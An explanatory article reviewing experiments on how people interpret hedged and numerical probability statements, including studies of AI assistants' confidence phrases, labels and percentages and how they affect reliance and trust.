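Serious illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones, which makes the effect of severity hard to isolate. In a 1990 experiment by Weber and Hilton, people estimated the percentage their doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance". According to Patt and Schrag, participants at first gave lower estimates for serious conditions such as cancer. After the researchers told them that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening ones. Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which a grave event draws people's attention to higher probabilities.

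Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), proposed that listeners hear a hedge as tact. A doctor who says "you will possibly go deaf" may be unsure, or may be fairly sure and trying to soften the news. A listener who assumes the doctor is being tactful will think deafness is more likely.

Participants in France imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4% in the country. For each condition, participants rated how well every percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. At the end, they said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully. The analysis covered the 810 people who considered deafness the worse news. The table gives the average best-fitting percentage, with the number of people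 in brackets.

| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| He was unsure | 57% (669) | 55% (324) |
| He was being tactful | 71% (141) | 74% (486) |
| All participants | 59% (810) | 67% (810) |

Severity made little difference among people who gave the same explanation for the doctor's wording. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times gave almost identical estimates, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. But 60% of participants heard tact in the sentence about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. If only 17% had heard tact in both, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 58%, and the gap would have disappeared.

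Participants chose their percentages before they explained the doctor's motive. Someone who had just put deafness at 80% had a reason to say that the doctor was being tactful, so in some cases the explanation may have resulted from the high number instead of leading to it.

Readers are often right to take a hedge as tact, because people do hedge to be tactful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a 2001 analysis of American English in which 39% of probability terms served to save face rather than to express likelihood. In three experiments for *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, participants who were trying to be polite chose words that conveyed a different level of risk from those chosen by participants who were trying to inform. Politeness may also matter when probabilities are given as percentages. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do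 politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, ran four experiments on numerical probabilities and concluded that expectations of politeness affect them.

Tact can't be the whole explanation, though. Ulmer and colleagues list a 2011 study by Harris and Corner among those that found a severity effect with base rates held equal. People read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely", and they gave higher numbers when it would submerge an island than when high cliffs would keep the island safe. Such a forecast isn't personal bad news for the reader. Perhaps people give higher estimates for grave risks because underestimating them usually does more harm than overestimating them.

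Patt and Schrag gave 152 science students in Boston one of four questionnaires. Some students played the audience and read that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They most often took this to mean a 10–33% chance when the event was a few snow flurries, but a 1–10% chance when it was a devastating hurricane. Others played the forecaster and knew that the chance was 10%. They used stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries. Patt and Schrag inferred that broadcasters exaggerate dangers and audiences allow for this. Harris and Corner attributed the result to base rates instead, since a hurricane striking Boston may have seemed rarer than early snow.

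If Patt and Schrag are right, people take a phrase to mean a higher probability when they expect the speaker to play down a risk, and a lower one when they expect the speaker to exaggerate it. It isn't obvious which they expect from an AI assistant.

### Phrases that point towards or away from an outcome

"There is a small chance that the drug will help" and "It is doubtful that the drug will help" could both describe a 20% chance. The first draws attention to the drug helping, and the second to it failing. Psychologists call this directionality.

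A phrase's direction is whether it draws attention to reasons an event might happen or reasons it might not. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that a simple test is to ask people to continue the sentence with "because". People say that a tennis player has a chance of winning because she is strong and skilful, but that it is uncertain she will win because of her opponent's skills. Nearly everyone agrees on the direction of most phrases, even where they would disagree about the probability a phrase conveys.

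Phrases that convey about the same probability can lead people to give different advice, depending on whether they draw attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. When participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all said they would recommend it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, only a third did, even though people take both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. In another group, who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

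Such an effect cannot arise in the pipe example, because Marianne's advisers all had the same probability and the same treatment to weigh. Their advice still differed according to the wording. Anyone who converts hedges into percentages before studying them will miss this.

One reason may be that each phrase brings different arguments to mind. Another is that listeners learn something about the speaker from the choice of phrase. Teigen reports that people typically call an outcome "probable" when its estimated chance has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" when it has fallen from 90% to 60%. A listener who hears "quite uncertain" may therefore infer that the treatment used to seem more promising, or that the speaker is advising against it. On this account, the participants were treating the words as advice, which isn't irrational.

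A listener who hears "possible" as encouragement or "uncertain" as a warning is right only if the speaker chose the word for that reason. A language model may write "possible" in one reply and "uncertain" in another when the evidence is the same, and a user who draws that inference would then be mistaken.

Direction also affects how people combine opinions. If two financial analysts both say that a share is "rather likely" to rise, people conclude that a rise is more likely than either analyst said. If both say that it is "not completely certain" to rise, people conclude that a rise is less likely than either said. Someone who asks two assistants the same question could therefore raise or lower their own estimate depending on how the assistants phrase the same probabilities.

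Among assistants' usual hedges, "I think" and "It might be", which OpenAI recommends, seem to steer readers towards the answer, while "I'm not sure" seems to steer them away from it. "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869" does both.

### Doubt in the speaker and doubt in the world

"I'm not certain when the Suez Canal opened" suggests that a better-informed source could settle the matter, while "It is uncertain when the Suez Canal opened" suggests that historians don't know. The second sentence is false, and the difference matters a great deal to a user deciding whether to look the date up.

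In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) tested what listeners infer from the choice of pronoun. They changed only the pronoun, because earlier studies had often changed other words too. In one experiment, 256 French speakers judged three football predictions by a man called Leo. He began each prediction with either "I am" or "It is", followed by "very uncertain", "not certain" or "almost certain" that a team would win.

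The pronoun had no detectable effect on how likely people thought a win was. On a scale from 0 (certain not to win) to 10 (certain to win), the three phrases averaged 3.2, 4.3 and 7.7. But people found the "it" predictions more informative and more often thought they were based on statistics. For "not certain" and "almost certain", though not for "very uncertain", they also tended to think Leo was more knowledgeable and were more willing to use his prediction in a bet. Participants chose which version they saw by picking a web link at random, which is less reliable than having the researchers assign them.

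A second experiment, with 81 psychology students in Birmingham, made the speaker either a football enthusiast or someone who had barely followed the league. The effect reversed for the enthusiast. Participants thought the enthusiast more knowledgeable when he said "I am almost certain", and the novice more knowledgeable when he said "It is almost certain". Their willingness to bet followed the same pattern but fell just short of statistical significance. This would be weak evidence alone, because each combination of speaker and pronoun had only about 20 people. However, Fox and Malle had found something similar in 1997. Most people preferred to follow a professor who gave a personal estimate, but an undergraduate who gave an impersonal one.

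The reversal makes some sense, because an expert's own judgement is worth having, while a novice is more convincing when he seems to be passing on facts. The better pronoun for an AI assistant may therefore depend on whether the user regards the assistant as an expert. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, which compared "I'm not sure" with "It's unclear", is more directly relevant to AI assistants because the speaker was an AI system.

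The pronoun matters even when the phrase includes a number. According to Teigen, people say "I am 70% certain" that someone will win a race but "it is 60% certain" about the same race. Juanchich and colleagues describe another study by Løhre and Teigen, in which people thought a doctor should be at least 69% certain before advising a new treatment if the estimate was personal ("I"), but 60% was enough if it was impersonal ("it").

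### The same phrases from different AI systems

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reused the rely-or-look-it-up game from *Relying on the Unreliable* and varied the setting. Participants saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, but never the answer. Their pay did not depend on their score.

The openings were the phrases that nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced most often. The researchers sorted them into confident ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") and doubtful ("It could be"). The models are long out of date, but the experiments test how people respond to the phrases. Each of the three experiments had 50 new participants. Each participant dealt with several agents, and comparing people only with themselves removes much of the variation in how individuals understand words.

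One experiment varied the subject. The table shows how often participants relied on the agent.

| Opening | College mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Participants relied on moderate openings more often in the two mathematical subjects than in the others, and on doubtful openings about twice as often. The pattern was less consistent for confident openings, which people relied on more often in philosophy than in algebra. The largest difference that Zhou and colleagues mention for a single phrase is for "I would say it's", which people relied on 17% more often in mathematics than in religion.

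Zhou and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the agent in algebra because people think of computers as good at calculation. If so, this resembles the base-rate effect, with readers averaging the hedge with a high expectation that the machine is right. Zhou and colleagues found this expectation ironic because language models of the time completed text and did not really calculate. The expectation would be better founded today, since current models are much stronger at mathematics. Another possible explanation is that participants doubted they could look up or understand the algebra answers themselves.

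In a second experiment, two agents used identical hedges, but one opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". The greetings raised the agent's warmth ratings by 33% and its competence ratings by 8%. Reliance rose by only 1.7% on average, and by 2.9% for the most effective greeting.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 30% difference in reliance linked to perceived competence. The researchers got that figure by grouping participants by how competent they found the greeting agent and comparing the groups. It is a correlation, and people already inclined to rely on the agent may have rated it as more competent. The greeting, which the researchers did control, had a small effect.

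The third experiment tested whether an agent's other replies change how people interpret a phrase. Two agents answered the same 30 geography questions, and both used moderate openings for 20 of them. For the other ten, one agent sounded confident and the other doubtful.

| Opening | Mostly confident agent | Mostly doubtful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
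| Doubtful | not used | 9.6% |

People relied on the same moderate phrases more when they came from the doubtful agent. The difference was 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 18% for "I think it's". People seem to judge a phrase against what the speaker says elsewhere, so "I'm pretty sure" sounds less confident than usual from an agent that often says "I'm certain" and more confident than usual from one that often says "It could be".

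This happened even though people preferred the confident agent. They rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident one, and about 40% were willing to work with it again, against 74%. Across all 30 questions, the figures in the table imply that people relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the doubtful one about 41%. People would therefore rely less on a habitually hesitant assistant overall, but more on it when it says "I'm pretty sure".

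Calibration doesn't capture differences in how people read the same phrase. Suppose two assistants are right equally often when they say "I'm pretty sure", but people follow one of them more. A researcher who assigns the phrase a single probability will still find the two equally well calibrated on it.

Participants never saw an answer, so they had little besides the hedge to judge by, and wording may matter less in ordinary use. All participants were in the United States and all questions were in English, so the results don't show whether reliance differs between languages.

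### Human and machine speakers

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports how people read hedges attributed to other people. In its baseline study, 94 people read sentences in which a named, imaginary speaker "believes it is likely" that something is true, and estimated how probable the speaker thought it was. The researchers used statements that readers could not verify, so that their own knowledge would not affect the estimates. Average estimates rose in the expected order across 14 expressions. The study doesn't establish that people would give the same estimates if the speaker were a machine.

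A direct test would show every participant the same hedged answer and randomly assign whether they are told it came from a person or an AI system. None of the experiments described here did that, so the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that people treat AI systems and human speakers alike. Zhou and colleagues note that listeners also adjust quickly to how a particular human speaker uses hedged phrases, as Schuster and Degen found in 2019. Other results suggest differences. Among people, someone who seems warmer tends to seem less competent, but the greetings in *REL-A.I.* raised ratings of both warmth and competence. The extra reliance on mathematical answers may also be specific to machines. Users also disagree about what an AI system's "confidence" refers to.

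It is unclear whether users think AI assistants hedge out of tact. In the French experiment, people who thought the doctor was expressing uncertainty rather than being tactful put the probability of "possible" deafness at 55%, compared with 67% for the whole group. If users don't expect tact from an assistant, they may read its "possibly" about a grave illness as closer to the lower figure. But assistants greet, apologise and console, so some users may read their hedges as tactful.

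AI assistants may also use these words differently from their users. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which 19 language models put numbers on 11 probability expressions and gave higher numbers than the human averages collected by Mosteller and Youtz. If models use the words the same way when writing, users will take an assistant's "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model's own number for the word. For words above 50%, this gap would add to readers' usual tendency to interpret such words as closer to 50%. But the test measured how models interpret phrases, and a model may not choose its own hedges by the same numbers.

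## Words, numbers or labels

An assistant that is about 70% sure of a date could write that the date is "probably" right, give the figure of 70%, or put a label such as "medium confidence" under the answer. People read "probably" in very different ways, which is a reason to prefer the number, but words have some advantages and numbers can also mislead.

One advantage of numbers, Teigen points out, is that they are precise and can be used directly in further calculations. Suppose a day trip works only if the ferry runs (an 80% chance) and the museum is open (a 70% chance). If the two are unrelated, the trip has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of working, which someone told only that both are "likely" could not calculate.

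People can also check percentages by comparing them with how often the answers turn out to be right (calibration), but it is hard to say what share of right answers would show that "likely" was wrong. As Mandel and Irwin note in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that some speakers may prefer words because they are harder to prove wrong.

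Words are more familiar than numbers, and they don't look like the result of a calculation. Teigen gives the example of a doctor, who will find it easier and more fitting to say a patient likely has flu than to come up with a figure of 70%. Budescu and Wallsten proposed that an estimate should be only as precise as the speaker's knowledge allows. By that standard, an assistant claims too much precision if it writes "73%" with no basis for telling 73% from 65%.

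This objection works better against false precision than against numbers in general, since a range such as "60% to 80%" is also numerical. People may also get used to numbers. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that Barnes ran in his Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think they had calculated the figures. Barnes reported that they came to accept the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

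### What speakers choose and what listeners want

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words and receiving them as numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox, and Wallsten and colleagues reported it again in 1993. According to Mandel and Irwin, speakers find words easier to produce, and many believe their audience can't handle numbers.

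Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, most lay people preferred to get health risks as numbers, either alone or with words. But Teigen cites work by Juanchich and Sirota in which listeners cared less about getting a number when nobody knew the probability precisely.

OpenAI's rules favour hedges in words, which makes ChatGPT behave like a typical human speaker. Users who want a number can ask for one, but few seem to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots at least monthly. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer.

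A preference for numbers is also weak evidence that people understand them better. Testing whether they do requires an experiment in which the researchers know what the writer meant.

### Printing the number beside the word

Wintle and colleagues ran such an experiment with 924 people, mostly Australians. Participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. US intelligence agencies officially define these phrases as probability ranges, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". Participants gave their best estimate of the probability the writers meant, and the lowest and highest it could be. The researchers randomly varied how participants could find the official definition.

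| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 59% | 32% |
| Word, with a link to a table of definitions | 64% | 39% |
| Word, with the definition on hovering the mouse | 65% | 40% |
| Word, with the definition in brackets | 82% | 66% |

Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the other range is 5–20%, the ranges share 5–15% and together span 1–20%, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

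The link and the hover text helped little, mainly because most people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and 46% of those with the hover text said they had used it, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among people who did use them, overlap rose to 44% for the link and 49% for the hover text, still well below the figure for the brackets. If an assistant's hedges are explained on a help page, most users will probably never see the explanation.

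Even when the range appeared in brackets in the sentence itself, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. Still, the 59% for words alone is high compared with the 21% in a similar experiment using the climate panel's definitions. The intelligence definitions are closer to ordinary usage and don't overlap, which probably helped. The participants had also signed up to hear more about a research project, so they may have been more attentive than most readers.

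This experiment didn't test numbers alone, so it can't show whether adding a word to a number makes a difference. Mandel and Irwin included that comparison when they gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, using NATO's definitions of "likely" (60–90%) and "unlikely" (10–40%). Among people who had first seen NATO's full table, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate inside the range, compared with 69% of those who read only the range and 69% of those who read both.

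Words alone conveyed probability poorly. The typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Of the people who read only a word, 37% answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who read a word and a number together and 6% of those who read only a number. About one in nine gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people don't connect such words with numbers at all.

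The forecast may have made matters worse, because it said that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. Someone with no other figure might have relied on "half". If so, the experiment is a poor guide to how people read "likely" in an ordinary sentence, but it is still a case where a printed number prevented a mistake.

### When the word and the number disagree

Pairing a word with a number, as in "likely, about 70%", may not combine the advantages of both formats. European medicine leaflets have done this for years, with phrases such as "common" followed by "up to 1 in 10", and the results give reason for caution.

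People overestimate the risk of side effects when it is described only in words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people took verbal descriptions to mean higher probabilities than the equivalent numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients on statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who were given the number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2.1%.

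Adding the number to the word doesn't fully solve the problem. Peter Knapp and two colleagues tested this with 339 people who read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug, with the risks given either as numbers alone or as words and numbers together. According to Yang and colleagues, people who saw words and numbers gave higher estimates for every side effect, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Mandel and Irwin add that both groups overestimated the risks and that estimates varied more among people who saw the combination.

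Knapp, quoted by the University of York, cautioned that this was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers only two studies that compared words plus numbers with numbers alone, possibly including Knapp's. One had mixed results and the other found no difference. In two further studies, words alone raised expectations of side effects more than words plus numbers did. So it seems to help to give a number along with a word, but the number alone may be better.

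The harm may depend on how far apart the word and the number are, and in the leaflets they are very far apart. Suppose a reader's estimate is an average of the two, with 90% of the weight on the number and 10% on the word. With the statin figures, the combination gives

$$0.9 \times 8.1\% + 0.1 \times 34.2\% \approx 10.7\%$$

which is about a third too high. The same reader would interpret "likely, about 70%" as 70.2%, because "likely" alone averages 72%. The model is invented, and Mandel and Irwin's experiment is only a weak test of it. Their participants typically read the words as about 50%, but adding the words to the ranges did no visible harm. With 10% of the weight, a reading of 50% would pull an estimate of 75% down only to 72.5%, still well inside NATO's range for "likely".

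An assistant that adds a word to its percentage should therefore choose one that most people would already use for that number, as in "likely, about 70%". "Unlikely, about 2%" is riskier, because people on average read "unlikely" as 18%.

Official definitions aren't a safe guide to choosing a word, partly because they differ. "Likely" means 55–80% to US intelligence agencies, 60–90% to NATO, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

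### How a food safety agency words its doubts

EFSA, which assesses food risks for the European Union, tells its writers never to replace a scientist's number with a word (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*). If the scientists give both a number and a word, the number should come first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English speakers interpret the pair more consistently in that order.

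Much of the guidance is meant to keep readers from confusing certainty with frequency. Readers could take "a 10% probability that the additive is harmful" to mean that the additive harms 10% of people. Hart and colleagues therefore recommend "% certain" for how sure the experts are, and frequencies for how often something happens. For example, the experts might be "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep" would catch a virus. Hart and colleagues avoid "confidence" because the word has a technical meaning in statistics. They also recommend stating certainty about the more likely outcome, so 5% certainty that something will happen becomes 95% certainty that it won't.

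"Likely, about 70%" breaks two of these rules, since it puts the word before the number and uses "about". Hart and colleagues discourage "about" because readers disagree on how wide a range it implies. For an assistant, "60–80% certain (likely)" would be closer to their advice, though it sounds a little stiff in conversation.

Frequencies are harder for an AI assistant to use. "Up to 1 in 10 patients" describes a group of real patients, but the date the Suez Canal opened is a single fact, with no group to count. The assistant would have to invent one, such as a hundred questions that it answers with equal confidence. Hart and colleagues mention a study of weather forecasts in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, so the extra effort may not help readers.

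Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was limited and they based some of the rules on their own judgement. They also assume that scientists have already worked out a defensible number, so their guidance applies to an assistant's percentage only if that percentage is reasonably well calibrated.

### What doubt costs in trust

Organisations often worry that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether the format used to express uncertainty affects trust. In the first experiment, participants read a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence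 saying there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the figure, but the sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

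The two versions gave readers different information, so this isn't purely a comparison of words with numbers. The range extends only about 5% either side of the estimate, which is reassuring. "Somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how large the error might be, and they rated the figure as more uncertain after reading it. Trusting a number less because it seems less certain is sensible. But vagueness can't fully explain the result, because changing the sentence to "slightly higher or lower" or "a lot higher or lower" made little difference to how uncertain the figure seemed.

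Readers took no notice of some hedging words, so those words did not reduce trust. Calling a figure "estimated", for example, did not change how uncertain people thought it was or how much they trusted it. An assistant that relies on such mild words may keep its users' trust only because they don't realise it has expressed doubt.

The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem more uncertain but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. No version of the article included an explicit sentence about uncertainty, so the trial supports only the finding about ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies in which a bare statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in the information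 more than a range did.

None of this work tested "likely" or "probably". What it did test is closest to a general warning that an assistant might write, such as "I may be wrong about this", which gives the reader no idea how likely an error is. When a question has a numerical answer, a range would be better. "Between 40 and 50 kilometres" gives the user more information than "roughly 45 kilometres, but this could be off".

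### Two advisers who agree

When two advisers give the same forecast, people tend to reach a more extreme conclusion if it is in words than if it is in numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found this in eight studies with 7,334 people. When two advisers both called a rise in a share price "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". When both put the chance at 60–69%, most people concluded that it was 60–69%. Low probabilities followed the same pattern: two forecasts of "rather unlikely" became "quite unlikely", while two of 30–39% stayed at 30–39%.

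Either response can be correct, depending on where the advisers got their information. Suppose that a rise and a fall seemed equally likely at first, and that each adviser has separate evidence that would justify 60% alone. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a rise by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Together they give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or

$$\frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 69\%$$

If both advisers got their forecast from the same newspaper, the answer is still 60%, because their agreement adds no information. People who treat a second number as repetition but a second verbal forecast as further evidence will be right in some cases and wrong in others. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that the researchers tested several explanations for this difference without finding strong support for any. They thought it unlikely that people believed a second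 verbal forecast contained more new information than a second number.

Asking two AI assistants the same question is probably closer to the newspaper case, since the assistants are likely to have learned from much of the same text. If both reply "likely", the user may become more confident than the evidence warrants. That risk should be smaller if both reply "70%".

### Labels, percentages and sources on one chatbot answer

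In 2025, Warren and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of formats for AI answers, using eight interviews, the survey mentioned above and an experiment with 5,151 people. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

Of the survey's 1,000 respondents, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions, 77% said so for legal questions and 59% for everyday ones such as recipes. About 81% had noticed an inaccurate answer at least once in the previous month. Nearly all said they checked answers some of the time, mostly by searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources or reading what other people had written.

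In the experiment, each participant looked at a screenshot of one question and its answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about the dose of a blood pressure drug, caring for a snake plant or calculating an object's acceleration. Half of the versions had a wrong answer, such as watering the plant every day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six designs.

| Design | High confidence | Low confidence |
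|---|---|---|
| No indicator | – | – |
| Label under the answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Percentage under the answer | 85% | 30% |
| Label in a separate chat bubble | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Source icons | – | – |
| Source icons and worded confidence | Plant experts agree | Few sources give the same instructions |

Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right and then rated the chatbot again. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect was small, but right and wrong answers were also rated 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings as much as the content of the answer did, even though it was unrelated to accuracy.

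The differences between designs were even smaller. Before learning the truth, people trusted the chatbot least when it showed percentages. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with labels and 0.16 higher with source icons. No design differed significantly from having no indicator. Layout seemed to matter about as much as format, since people had a worse impression of the chatbot when the same label appeared in a more prominent bubble.

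Warren and colleagues' results don't show that labels work better than percentages. Half of the answers were wrong, so a design that lowers trust isn't necessarily a bad one. The two formats also may not have expressed the same amount of doubt. If many readers take "low confidence" to mean 50%, a figure of 30% is a much stronger warning. They didn't ask what number people attached to the labels, and the formats might have ranked differently if the chatbot had shown 95% and 60%.

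Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the design no longer affected their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when they learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. With right and wrong answers pooled, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. The effect of confidence depended on whether the answer was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly.

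That fits what the interviewees said. Most found it acceptable, if confusing, for a chatbot to be right after signalling low confidence, but one 17-year-old said that after a confident error he would probably not use AI again. The effect in the experiment was much milder, and some of it may have occurred because a high-confidence signal raised trust to begin with, so trust had further to fall when the answer turned out to be wrong.

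All of these results are impressions of a single screenshot. Participants did not have to act on the advice, for example by watering a plant or taking a pill. They also could not click on a source or learn whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy. The experiment therefore measured trust, not reliance, and small differences in ratings may not change what people do.

### What "85% confident" means

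Percentages avoid disagreement about how likely "likely" is, but readers can still disagree about what the percentage refers to. In interviews, Warren and colleagues showed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, especially for health questions, but some found them vague because nothing explained where the figures came from.

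The interviewees interpreted confidence figures in several ways. The table shows what each interpretation would mean for an invented answer that lists 20 facts and is marked "85% confident".

| Reading | What the user would expect | What the user might do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is right | A 15% chance that the answer is wrong | Check it if an error would be costly |
| Share of the answer that is right | 17 correct facts and three errors | Look for the three errors |
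| Share of the answer that comes from the cited source | 17 facts from the source and three from elsewhere | Check the three unsourced facts |
| The chatbot has already verified the answer | An answer that needs no more checking | Nothing |

One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between readings of the figure within an hour-long interview without seeming to notice. The interviews show that the figure is ambiguous, but a sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is.

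The ambiguity is worse for long answers. "There is an 85% chance that the canal opened in 1869" is unlikely to mean that 85% of the date is right. But for a page of medical advice, all the readings in the table are plausible, and even "the probability that the answer is right" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether an answer with one minor error counts as right. One interviewee proposed marking the passages with lower confidence, which would remove much of the confusion.

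Hart and colleagues' advice would also help. "I am 85% certain that the usual starting dose is 100 mg" shows which claim the number applies to and makes clear that the number is a judgement, unlike a bare "Confidence: 85%" at the bottom of the screen.

### Matching the format to the task

The evidence for using numbers is strongest when a user has to weigh a risk against a cost. The neighbours with the freezing pipes disagreed only about what "unlikely" meant, so a single figure would have settled the matter. Numbers are also better for combining several uncertain steps or comparing two advisers' opinions.

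Words are good enough when the user only needs to know which answers are less certain than others, because people largely agree on how to rank the common phrases. Using them is also more honest when there is no basis for a number. The evidence for combining a word with a number is strongest when people already have to use the word, as in an intelligence report with standard terms, and the number can clarify its meaning. There is little evidence that adding a word to a clear number improves understanding.

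Labels are the hardest option to justify. They take up little space, but "high confidence" is as vague as "likely". Their only observed advantage over percentages was that people trusted the answers slightly more, and half of those answers were wrong. Sources serve a different purpose because they give the user something to check. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw source icons alongside confidence expressed in words were the most satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer, although they couldn't open the sources.

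An assistant needn't show users its uncertainty in the same format it uses internally. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty (2025)* reports that a model trained to state its uncertainty as a number did so about as faithfully as versions trained to use words. An assistant with such a number could choose words to suit each user. If it was 75% sure, it might say "very likely" to someone who takes "likely" to mean 60%, and something weaker than "likely" to someone who takes that word to mean 90%. It would first have to learn how each person reads the words, perhaps by asking them.

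## Whether hedges stop people from following wrong answers

In most experiments with AI systems, hedges reduced how often people followed wrong answers, but many people still followed wrong answers that were hedged. A reader may understand exactly how much doubt a hedge expresses and still adopt the answer because they don't have a better one.

### Medical questions and an unreliable search engine

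The most detailed evidence comes from the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a fictional AI search engine was wrong half the time. One of the four groups saw no AI answers, and another saw answers without hedges. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could consult other sources.

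| Measure | No AI answers | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 35.3% | 67.0% | 59.9% | 52.2% |
| Final answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
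| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Opened a linked source | – | 2.7% | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Reported searching the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

These are estimates from statistical models, so the rows don't add up exactly. The estimates for opening links are far below the raw figures of about 31% to 35% because people differed so much in how often they opened them. In the group with impersonal hedges, 50 of the 94 participants never opened a link, while 17 opened at least one on every question. The differences in link use between the three groups could easily be due to chance.

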